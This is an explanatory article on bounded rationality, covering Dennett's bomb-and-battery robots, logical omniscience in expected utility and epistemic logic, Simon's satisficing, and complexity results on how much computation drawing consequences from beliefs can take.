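# Bounded rationality: when an agent cannot work out what follows from what it knows

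## What does it mean to know something and be unable to use it?

The economist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for good choice by agents with limited information and computing power. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, firm, animal or computer program. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have taken up the idea, largely because the older theory of rational choice accounts for missing facts but hardly for an inability to calculate.

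An agent that lacks a fact needs evidence, while one that has the facts but cannot work out in time what follows from them needs computation, which may mean more steps of reasoning, faster steps or better-chosen ones. An observer may not be able to tell which the agent lacked, since lacking either can lead to a wrong or late action.

### Dennett's robots

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about a robot named R1. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along with the battery.

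R1 already had the information it needed, so more evidence would not have helped. Its plan to recover the battery relied on the principle that things on a wagon move with it, and it only had to apply the same principle to the bomb. The conclusion that the bomb would come out too was a deductive consequence of what R1 knew. A claim is a deductive consequence of some premises when it cannot be false while all of them are true.

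The designers in the story then build R1D1, a robot that deduces the consequences of its plans, including side effects. Facing the same room, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. It then starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels, but the bomb explodes before it finishes. These deductions are valid but useless. Any set of premises has infinitely many consequences. For example, "the bomb is on the wagon" implies "the bomb is on the wagon or the walls are blue", and any other claim could follow the "or". A machine that derives consequences in no useful order may therefore never reach the one it needs.

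A third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the door, still adding to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. Sorting saves R2D1 no work, because it has to derive each consequence before it can discard it. Dennett cites a related point from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a new axiom in a purely deductive system can only permit further theorems. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add statements about how irrelevant they are.

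Dennett isolates the shortage of computation in one variation on the story by supposing that R1D1 knows the exact probability of everything its actions might bring about. It assigns 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves. R1D1 has all the information relevant to the decision, but it still has to find the last of those numbers among all the others before the bomb explodes. Dennett similarly distinguishes stupidity from ignorance. His example of stupidity is someone who lights a match to look into a fuel tank, despite presumably knowing what matches and fuel do.

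Dennett himself was writing about the frame problem. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes used the term narrowly, for a problem about describing actions in logic. Moving a block does not change its colour, but a deductive system needs an axiom for that, and others for picking the block up and giving it away. With a hundred properties and a hundred kinds of action, it could need ten thousand such axioms. An early shortcut was to assume that an action changes only what its definition lists, and Dennett traces R1's mistake to this assumption.

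In the broad sense, which *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) also uses, the frame problem is the difficulty of explaining how any physical system can be sensitive to what is relevant when relevance changes with the context. So the robots need more than speed. A faster R1D1 would make more deductions before the explosion, but it would still have no way of choosing which to make first. "Computation" therefore has to cover both how many steps an agent can take and how well it chooses them.

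A rough way to tell whether computation was the missing thing is to imagine giving the agent more time and no new facts. R1, with another minute and some reason to use it, could have got the answer. Some other failures resemble R1's and do not pass this test:

- In forgetting, the premise itself is out of reach: in an experiment that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes, people who practised ten of twenty facts about a fictional island recalled the other ten worse than people who had practised none.
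- In weakness of will, the agent has already reached the right conclusion and acts against it, like a smoker who has done the sums and lights up anyway.
- Where evidence is lacking, no amount of thought can settle the question, as would have been the case if nobody had told R1 about the bomb and it had no way to see it.

### Explicit knowledge, implicit knowledge and logical omniscience

An agent's explicit knowledge is what it can produce and use now, and its implicit knowledge is everything that follows from that. According to Doyle's *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), the computer scientist Hector Levesque introduced this distinction for beliefs in 1984, defining an agent's explicit beliefs as those it will assent to and its implicit beliefs as their logical consequences. R1 knew explicitly that the bomb was on the wagon, but it knew only implicitly that the bomb would come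 out with the battery.

Explicit knowledge need not be stored in memory as a ready-made sentence. Most people have never considered whether mayonnaise dissolves knives (Dennett's example), yet they can answer easily. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of 83,190. A reader who has never seen this number will agree at once that it is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers. The same reader may need a moment to see that 91 is composite, though they have probably come across that fact before.

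The border between explicit and implicit knowledge is therefore not very sharp, and an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which Aaronson discusses, blurs it further. Asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591, a person who knows some algebra can quickly say yes, because (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Asked for the prime factors of 1591, the same person will probably be stuck for a while. Yet the two answers have the same content. Whether the person can use that content depends on the question, because finding the factors takes far more work than checking the product. The theory of computation makes this difference precise.

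Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If people were logically omniscient, anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win, and anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them, including those no mathematician has yet proved. Aaronson opens his essay with a remark by Alan Turing, who called it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact spring to mind along with the fact. Turing said philosophers and mathematicians are particularly prone to this fallacy. He added that the assumption is very useful in many circumstances, but that people too easily forget it is false.

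Hardly anyone claims that real people know everything that follows from what they know. Theories come to assume it through rules that each look harmless, such as "if you know P and you know Q, then you know P and Q". Most formal accounts of knowledge include rules like this, and a person can easily take any one such step. But the accounts don't limit how many steps the agent takes, so they treat it as knowing even conclusions that take a trillion steps to reach, more than a person could take in a lifetime.

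### Expected utility and the cost of thinking

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty involves the same assumption, although it is harder to see there. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ p(S) × U(S)

Here the sum runs over the situations S that might result from action A, p(S) is the probability of S if the agent does A, and U(S) is the utility of S. In Doyle's example, an action leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8. On this theory, a rational agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility.

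Nothing in the formula mentions logic. Logical omniscience comes in with the probabilities, by a short argument.

1. A logical truth must have probability 1. It holds in every possible situation, and the probabilities of all possible situations add up to 1.
2. If A entails B, then B cannot be less probable than A. Every situation in which A holds is one in which B holds as well, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative.
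3. If the agent is certain of A, so that P(A) = 1, then P(B) = 1 for every B that follows from A, whatever the length of the proof.

An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and a definition of π must therefore be certain of every digit of π. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, this means the theory allows no uncertain judgments about mathematical and logical statements.

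A defender of expected utility can reply that the theory concerns choices, not calculations. Doyle agrees that the agent has to choose an option that is in fact best, however it arrives there. A traveller may do well by copying a better-informed companion. A soldier who drops to the ground at the whistle of a shell has a good habit, because ducking takes little effort and stopping to judge whether the shell is dangerous can be fatal. The reply is fair for cases in which a habit or a companion happens to supply the right answer, but it does not help an agent when neither can.

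Leonard Savage, a statistician and one of the main builders of the theory, described such a case in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage from his draft. Someone has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, they would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage thought that some departures from the theory were inevitable and that some, such as not computing the digit in this case, were even laudable. He asked whether the theory could be improved by "making allowances within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would entail paradox. He was inclined to believe it would, but could not prove it.

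Suppose a correct guess wins $10 and computing the digit costs $12. Over many such bets, each on a different remote digit, someone who guesses at random will be right about one time in ten and gain an average of $1 a bet. Someone who always computes first will win every bet but lose $2 each time. The $12 is a deliberation cost, which is whatever an agent gives up by thinking: time, energy, money or a missed opportunity. For R1D1 it was a missed opportunity, with very serious consequences. The same calculation can be nearly harmless in one setting and ruinous in another. Doyle notes that a diagnosis is due much sooner in an emergency room than in a doctor's office.

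Adding a $12 charge for computing to the sum does not fix the theory by itself. To compare computing with guessing, the agent needs a probability that its guess is right, and the natural figure is one in ten. By the third step above, however, each possible value of the digit already has probability 1 or 0. An agent that satisfied the axioms would bet on the correct digit straight away and collect the full $10, so computing could never improve its position. The theory can therefore include the cost of computing but cannot represent its benefit. Later work on logical uncertainty examined whether an agent can coherently assign a probability of one in ten to a digit it has not computed.

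The difficulty extends beyond mathematical cases like Savage's. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who discussed the problem in the same year, called it entirely general and observed that it concerns logical consequence as much as logical truth. R1's plan supports his view, because the difficulty there was working out what followed from a plain fact about a wagon.

### Simon's proposal

In 1955, twelve years before Savage wrote, Simon attacked the same idealisation in economics. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with a kind of rational behaviour that suits the access to information and the "computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms", including humans, in the environments where they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the phrase "bounded rationality" to a book Simon published in 1957.

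Simon's reason was partly empirical. The classical theory requires a chooser to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, to rank all the pay-offs consistently, and to know either which outcome each action will produce or how probable each outcome is. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could, perform these computations in real choices of any complexity. This is an argument from silence, and he conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. He also said that the simplifications he proposed in place of the classical rules rested on casual observation.

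The other part of Simon's reason was conceptual, and it has probably lasted better. Economists already accepted that a chooser optimises within constraints, but they treated those constraints as features of the environment. Simon pointed out that some are features of the chooser. An animal's top speed limits what it can do, and nobody calls the animal irrational for not running faster. He argued that limits on how much it can compute may belong in the definition of rational choice in the same way. He meant this to apply both to how people and firms choose and to how they should.

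Both players in Simon's chess example see the whole board and know all the rules, so they do not lack information. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, or roughly 32 options per move. A machine that examined a billion variations a second would need some 30 million years to get through them. Simon tried a different procedure on two middle-game positions. He looked for a line of play that led to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's possible replies, and turned to another move if one of them spoiled it. This was an early form of what he later called satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, and it left him with fewer than 100 variations to examine in each position. Two positions are a small trial, and Simon did not claim that the saving was guaranteed. It depends on players being able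 to recognise a good share of won positions as won when they look at them.

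## How much computation can it take to draw a consequence?

Simon's imaginary chess machine would need 30 million years because each additional move multiplies the variations it has to examine. The possibilities can multiply in the same way when an agent draws consequences from ordinary beliefs. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Its results show how much an agent may have to compute before it can use what it already knows.

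### Checking beliefs row by row

Suppose someone believes that a lost key is in the drawer or in the coat, that if it is in the drawer then the drawer is locked, and that the drawer is not locked. These beliefs combine three propositions (the key is in the drawer, the key is in the coat, the drawer is locked). Each proposition is either true or false, so a truth table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, one for each combination. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. Exactly one row does, the one where the key is in the coat and not in the drawer, and the drawer is not locked.

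The same table shows what follows from the beliefs. A claim follows from a set of beliefs exactly when adding its denial would make the set inconsistent. Adding "the key is not in the coat" leaves no row in which everything is true, so the key must be in the coat. Any method for checking consistency can therefore also test whether a claim follows, with about the same amount of computation.

Checking one row is quick, but the number of rows doubles with every new proposition, so n propositions give 2ⁿ rows. The table below compares this growth with a procedure that takes n³ steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

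| Propositions (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. Faster hardware does little for an exponential procedure. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle problems ten times as large with the n³ procedure, but only about ten more propositions with the truth table, which takes exponential time.

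Computer scientists usually call polynomial time feasible and exponential time infeasible, though the rule has exceptions. Aaronson points out that a procedure with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, although only the first is exponential. He defends the rule because it has matched practical experience very often. The rule also hardly depends on the details of the machine.

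### Cherniak's estimate

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak worked out how large a truth table a computer could finish if it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton and had been running since the big bang.

1. A proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across and light travels at about 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, so the computer checks about 3 × 10²³ rows a second.
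2. Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows.
4. A table for 137 propositions has about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows, which just fits. A table for 138 has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, which does not.

The limit barely changes with different assumptions about hardware and time. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, about 13.8 billion years, lowers it only from 137 propositions to 136. A trillion such computers running in parallel would raise it by about 40. People know far more than 138 things. Cherniak estimates that an adult has 100,000 items of factual and common-sense knowledge and two million memories of particular events, though he calls this estimate crude.

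But the estimate assumes that all the beliefs need checking together. If 140 propositions fall into 14 groups of ten, and no belief connects one group with another, then 14 small tables with a total of 14,336 rows are enough. Much of what people know may divide into separate groups like this, since beliefs about a lost key seldom bear on beliefs about French grammar, but how much is an empirical question.

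However, checking only small combinations of beliefs can miss an inconsistency. "The key is in the drawer or the coat", "it is not in the drawer" and "it is not in the coat" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. Checking every pair of beliefs is therefore not enough. It would also be easy, since the 140 beliefs in Cherniak's problem form only 9,730 pairs, which a computer could check almost instantly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as one of checking about 10⁴² pairs, but that is the number of rows in the truth table.

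Drawing consequences is harder in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to the simple connectives. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every sentence and every set of premises, whether the sentence follows. Cherniak observed that the perfectly logical agent of standard theories would therefore have to do something no algorithm can do.

### Gödel's letter

Church's result puts no limit on how long a proof may be. On 20 March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about what happens when there is a limit. *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956) describes a hypothetical machine that takes a formula and a number n and determines whether the formula has a proof n symbols long.

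Such a machine is easy to design. It can check every string of n symbols to see whether any is a valid proof. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, there are 2ⁿ strings. Aaronson writes that for n = 1000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check them all.

Gödel wanted to know how fast the number of steps must grow for the best possible machine. He could show only that it grows at least in proportion to n. He wrote that if it grew no faster than n or n², machines could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms. A mathematician could choose a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless.

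Gödel thought it "entirely possible" that the growth was this slow. Nobody had proved that it was faster, and mathematicians had found equally large savings over trial and error in other problems. He asked, for instance, how much could be saved in testing whether a number is prime. In 2004 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a test that runs in polynomial time, so his hope was justified for primes.

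According to *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (Urquhart, 2010), the letter came to light around 1989, and its question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that a procedure can check in polynomial time. Consistency and Gödel's problem are both in NP. The certificate for consistency is a single row that makes every belief true, and the certificate for Gödel's problem is the proof.

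Every problem in P is also in NP. If the two classes were the same, finding an answer would never be much harder than checking one. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, researchers consider a proof beyond current techniques. Expert opinion has gone against Gödel's guess, largely because decades of work have produced no fast method for the hardest problems in NP.

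Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that deciding whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-complete, which means that the problem is in NP and that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. The proof takes any problem in NP and the procedure that checks its certificates, and describes a run of that procedure in simple propositions such as "at step 5, memory cell 12 holds a 1". The rules of the machine then become a set of beliefs about these propositions. The set is consistent if and only if some certificate passes the check, and writing the set down takes only polynomial time. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems are NP-complete, many with no obvious connection to logic.

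### A consequence with no short proof

An agent can show that a claim does not follow from its beliefs by giving one row of the truth table in which the beliefs are true and the claim is false. That row is a short certificate that the beliefs are consistent with the claim's negation. If the claim does follow, there may be no short certificate of the inconsistency. The agent has to rule out every such row or find a proof, so it matters how long proofs have to be.

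Armin Haken answered this question in 1985 for resolution, a method that many automated theorem provers use. Resolution has a single rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". To show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, a prover applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

Haken studied the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes without two of them sharing. With ten pigeons and nine holes, there are 90 simple propositions, such as "pigeon 4 is in hole 7". An agent could hold ten beliefs that a particular pigeon is in some hole, one for each pigeon, and another 405 that a particular pair of pigeons does not share a particular hole. Counting the pigeons and holes is enough to see that these 415 beliefs cannot all be true, but Haken proved that the length of even the shortest resolution proof of this grows exponentially with n.

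This result holds whether or not P equals NP. It concerns the length of the proof, not the difficulty of finding it, so even a prover that chose every step perfectly would have to write out an exponential number of steps.

But Haken's result applies only to resolution. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that an ordinary textbook system of logic has proofs of the pigeonhole principle that grow only polynomially. No one knows whether some system has short proofs of every truth of this simple logic. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that such a system exists only if inconsistency, like consistency, always has short certificates, which most researchers doubt. An agent with a richer set of rules than resolution may still escape the limit Haken proved.

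### Predicting, planning and playing

An agent also has to predict what will happen and choose what to do, and both can be as hard as proving a theorem. In Dennett's variation on the bomb story, R1D1 had the probability of every outcome and only had to find the one it needed. Real agents usually have to calculate the probabilities they need from other probabilities.

A Bayesian network compactly stores what an agent knows about probabilities by recording which variables depend directly on which others, and how strongly. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion joint combinations, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough to fix the probability of every combination. Yet Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities from Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

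The example of the lost key shows why. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each simple proposition is true, and another variable is true only when all the beliefs are. The probability that this variable is true is the share of truth-table rows in which every belief is true, which is 1/8 for the key and zero for an inconsistent set. A network can encode any set of beliefs this way, with a few intermediate variables to keep it small, so a fast way to calculate the probability would also be a fast way to check consistency. Guaranteeing a rough estimate is no easier, because an estimate that was always within a factor of two of the truth would still distinguish zero from any positive probability.

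Planning is probably harder still. Tom Bylander studied a standard planning language in which each action has preconditions and changes certain true-or-false facts. In 1994 he proved that deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and researchers expect it to contain more.

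One reason drawing a consequence can take so much computation is that a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. Suppose there is a row of lights, all off. An agent can turn on a light only if every light to its right is already on, and doing so turns all of those off. Turning on the whole row takes 7 actions with three lights and more than a trillion with 40. The puzzle can be fully described in a few lines, but even an agent that had worked out the plan for 40 lights would not have time to carry it out.

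The amount of computation needed to decide who can force a win at chess depends on the rules. Theorists study chess on an n-by-n board so that the size of the problem can grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the rules limit the length of the game. Without such a limit, it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for problems that hard, so this version of chess would remain infeasible even if P equalled NP.

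### How common are the hard cases?

All these results are about worst cases. A problem counts as hard if some of its instances take a long time, even if most are easy. Engineers use programs called satisfiability solvers to check whether constraints from chip design and scheduling are consistent, and these programs often succeed on sets with hundreds of thousands of propositions or more.

A typical solver tries a truth value for one proposition and works out which other values that forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new constraint that rules out the combination of choices responsible. If a contradiction involves only three of the 138 propositions, the new constraint eliminates an eighth of the truth table, or 2¹³⁵ rows, in one step. An ordinary laptop can usually settle a problem with 138 propositions in well under a second. So Cherniak's number is a limit only on checking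 beliefs with truth tables, the method he explicitly used.

When a standard solver finds a set of beliefs inconsistent, the constraints it has recorded amount to a resolution proof, so Haken's bound applies to the solver. It is therefore very slow on the pigeonhole beliefs unless its designers have added another method, such as counting.

Experiments on random problems give a better idea of where hard cases occur. Take n propositions and m random constraints, each of which links three propositions and rules out one of their eight combinations of truth values. A given row survives one constraint with probability 7/8, so the average number of rows that survive all of them is

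2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

This average falls below 1 once there are about 5.2 constraints for each proposition, so with large n nearly all sets beyond that ratio are inconsistent. The change from mostly consistent to mostly inconsistent comes earlier, at about 4.3, because a few sets with very many surviving rows pull the average up. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that a standard search procedure took by far the longest near this ratio. With fewer constraints the search soon finds one of many solutions, and with more it can abandon each line early because it soon hits a contradiction. Near 4.3 it often has to follow a line a long way before it reaches a contradiction.

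The ratio is a guide to difficulty only for random problems. Real sets of beliefs have structure, which can make drawing consequences easier, as with the chip designs, or harder, as with the pigeon example.

A different objection is that complexity classes describe infinite families of problems, so they don't strictly determine how hard any single problem is. Ordinary chess has a board of fixed size, and in principle a finite table could hold the best move for every position. Generalised checkers is also hard in the technical sense, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that ordinary checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Showing that a particular agent cannot work out a particular answer requires an estimate of the work for a specific problem size and method, like Simon's for chess and Cherniak's for the truth table.

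### Ways round, and their price

If P differs from NP, no procedure can be right about every set of beliefs and always finish in polynomial time. Cherniak concluded that the mind's program must be "quick-and-dirty", meaning fast but sometimes wrong or unable to answer. Logicians and computer scientists have looked for more systematic compromises.

One way to limit the computation is to restrict an agent's beliefs to Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a plain fact ("the bomb is on the wagon"), a rule with a single conclusion and no negative conditions ("if the bomb is on the wagon and the wagon moves, the bomb moves"), or a ban on certain facts being true together. To reason with them, the agent marks the facts, then marks the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all marked, and repeats this second step until it marks nothing new. Each round except the last marks at least one new proposition,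 so n propositions need at most n + 1 rounds. The agent's beliefs are inconsistent only if all the facts in some ban are marked at the end. The procedure takes polynomial time.

Everything R1 needed to know about the bomb fits this form, so the inference it failed to make was among those that take the least computation. An agent can miss even an easy consequence if it does not look for it.

Horn clauses, however, cannot express some common kinds of uncertainty, such as "The key is in the drawer or in the coat." An agent limited to Horn clauses would have to leave that belief out or commit to one of the two places. Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued in the 1980s that, in general, the more uncertainty a language can express, the more work it can take to reason in it.

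Depth-bounded logics keep the full language and limit the reasoning. LUCI Lab's *Logic and bounded rationality* distinguishes actual information, which an agent has and can reason from directly, from virtual information, which it supposes for the sake of argument. The depth to which an agent has to nest suppositions then measures how hard an inference is.

*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) turns this into levels of belief. Level 0 contains the claims the agent reaches without considering separate cases. A claim is in level 1 if, for some proposition, the agent reaches the claim at level 0 both by supposing the proposition true and by supposing it false. Level 2 allows one more supposition inside each case, and so on.

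Say an agent knows that the key is in the drawer or the coat, that if it is in the drawer it is in the house, and that if it is in the coat it is in the house. "The key is in the house" is in level 1, because it follows whether the agent supposes that the key is in the drawer or that it is not. In the first case it follows directly. In the second, the key must be in the coat, and so it is in the house.

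With n propositions and suppositions nested to depth k, the agent has at most (2n)ᵏ branches to explore. For 100 propositions, that is 40,000 branches at depth 2 and 320 billion at depth 5. At a fixed depth, the number grows only polynomially with n, but the agent will miss every conclusion that requires a greater depth. Klassen and colleagues leave a separate mechanism to decide how much effort the agent should make in a given situation.

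The levels are also only a rough guide to what people find easy. Most people would probably conclude R at once from "P or Q" and "if P or Q, then R", but that conclusion is not in level 0.

An agent can also do the work before the question arises. Instead of searching, chess programs can look up the result of perfect play in endgame tables, which cover every position with up to seven pieces. The soldier who drops at the whistle of a shell also relies on an answer prepared in advance. But a table that covers every combination of n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ entries, so the work of preparing it and the space needed to store it grow exponentially. The seven-piece tables cover more than 400 trillion positions, and an eighth piece would multiply that roughly a hundredfold. Preparation helps only with questions that the agent or its designer expected.

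## Does an agent know what it has not worked out, and ought it to?

An agent with no time to search cannot answer a question that nobody prepared for, even if its beliefs already imply the answer. Logicians and philosophers disagree about whether such an agent knows the answer and whether it is at fault for not having it.

### How the standard model produces omniscience

The usual formal model of knowledge goes back to *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. For the lost key, each of the eight rows of the truth table can serve as a world. Someone who knows nothing about the key or the drawer considers all eight possible, and rules some of them out with each thing they learn. The truth condition for "knows" is:

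The agent knows P if and only if P is true in every world that the agent considers possible.

Logical omniscience follows in a few lines. Suppose an agent knows P and also knows "if P then Q".

1. By the truth condition, both sentences are true in every world the agent considers possible.
2. In any one of those worlds, Q must be true as well, because "if P then Q" is false wherever P is true and Q is false.
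3. Q is therefore true in every world the agent considers possible.
4. By the truth condition again, the agent knows Q.

In the possible-worlds model, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, a property logicians call closure under implication. It also knows every logical truth, since a logical truth holds in all worlds and so in all those the agent considers possible. The truth condition for knowledge does not involve reasoning, so an agent that rules out some worlds immediately knows every consequence of what it has learned.

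In the standard model, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. This is right for implicit knowledge, which Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, points out is worth studying when the question is what information an agent has stored. The model goes wrong when it is used to describe explicit knowledge. Many codes, for example, are safe only because an eavesdropper who sees a very large number cannot find its prime factors. In the standard model, anyone who knows the number and the rules of arithmetic also knows the factors, so the eavesdropper could read every message.

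### Four repairs

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of changing the model so that an agent can miss consequences of what it knows. Each replaces or adjusts the truth condition for "knows".

| Approach | What it adds to the model | The agent knows P if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | For each world, a list of sentences | P is on the list for the world the agent is in |
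| Awareness | For each world, a set of sentences the agent is aware of | P is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of P |
| Algorithmic knowledge | A procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to any sentence | The procedure answers "Yes" to P |
| Impossible worlds | Worlds that need not obey logic, each with its own list of true sentences | P is true in every world the agent considers possible, including the impossible ones |

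All four can describe the eavesdropper. The list may lack the sentence that gives the factors, or the eavesdropper may be unaware of that sentence. A procedure that stops after an hour may return "?". Or the eavesdropper may consider possible a world in which the number has different factors, although no such world could exist.

In the basic setting, the four approaches can capture exactly the same states of knowledge. For any finite list of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the description is true and the agent knows only the sentences on the list. In a syntactic model, the modeller can write down the list. With algorithmic knowledge, the modeller can program the procedure to return "Yes" for exactly those sentences. With impossible worlds, the agent considers only one world possible, and it is an impossible world where only the listed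 sentences are true.

For awareness, the proof supposes that the agent considers no world possible. Every sentence is then true in every world the agent considers possible, because there is no such world where it could be false. The first half of the truth condition therefore excludes nothing, so the list can serve as the set of sentences the agent is aware of.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a model that can fit any list rules nothing out. Halpern and Pucella show that, in this setting, no special laws of knowledge hold in any of the four approaches. The only laws that hold are those of ordinary logic, which treats "the agent knows P" as a simple sentence, so the fact that an agent knows one thing does not imply that it knows anything else.

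Awareness, impossible-worlds, syntactic and algorithmic models are no longer equivalent once the agent must consider at least one logically possible world possible. Everything the agent knows must then be true together in that world, so awareness and impossible-worlds models can't represent it as knowing an inconsistent list of sentences. Syntactic and algorithmic models still can, because their truth conditions don't depend on which worlds the agent considers possible. This matters for limited agents, because someone could hold all 415 beliefs about ten pigeons and nine holes without noticing that they cannot all be true. At least one of those beliefs is false, so they cannot all be knowledge, but logicians use the same models for knowledge and belief.

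The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches also differ on whether an agent that knows that it knows something must know that thing. Suppose an agent knows that it knows the key is in the coat. On the impossible-worlds approach, "the agent knows the key is in the coat" is true in the logically possible world the agent considers possible. By the truth condition, "the key is in the coat" is then true in every world the agent considers possible, so the agent must know that too. On the awareness approach, the agent need not know it, because it can be aware of the longer sentence without being aware of the shorter one.

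Requiring a possible world matters once the model includes probabilities. The agent has to distribute the probabilities over some worlds, so the trick with the empty set no longer works.

### Easy steps and hard conclusions

It is therefore simple to describe an agent that does not know everything, but harder to describe one that misses difficult consequences and still draws easy ones, as Rasmussen asks. An agent that knows it is snowing, and knows that it is cold whenever it snows, should be able to conclude that it is cold. But its knowledge should not be closed under this inference rule or any other, because the agent will not apply the rule indefinitely.

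Impossible worlds illustrate the dilemma. If the modeller lets them break any rule of logic, an agent may know that it is snowing and that snow means cold, without knowing that it is cold or anything else that follows. If the modeller makes every impossible world obey some rule of logic, the agent knows everything that follows from its knowledge by that rule, however many applications it takes.

Requiring the worlds to obey only easy rules of inference still makes the agent omniscient. Rasmussen, crediting the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Mark Jago, explains why. Suppose some premises are true in an impossible world but one of their remote consequences is not. The consequence can be proved from the premises in easy steps, and at least one of those steps must have premises that are true in that world and a conclusion that is not. The world therefore breaks an easy rule. So a world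 that obeys every easy rule must also obey every rule that can be derived from them. The same argument applies to awareness if the modeller requires the agent to be aware of every easy consequence of what it is aware of.

Any fixed set of conclusions short of omniscience, such as a level in a depth-bounded logic, leaves out some that are only a short step beyond what the agent has reached. Rasmussen argues that this happens because all these models describe only where an agent's reasoning ends. A model needs to include the reasoning itself to represent the difference between being able to take a step and having already taken it.

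Solaki, in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, includes it by giving inferences a cost. The agent has a set of inference rules it can use and a limited cognitive capacity. Each rule has a cost in resources such as time, memory and attention. "Knows" keeps Hintikka's truth condition, but the agent can also consider impossible worlds. "P is true after the agent applies rule R" holds if and only if three conditions are met:

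- the agent's capacity is at least as great as the cost of R for each resource;
- R is one of the rules available to the agent;
- P is true in the model once the agent has applied R.

In the model, applying a rule reduces the agent's capacity by the amount the rule uses. It then adds the rule's conclusion to each impossible world that contains the premises and that the agent considers possible. If the conclusion contradicts something in that world, the agent stops considering the world possible.

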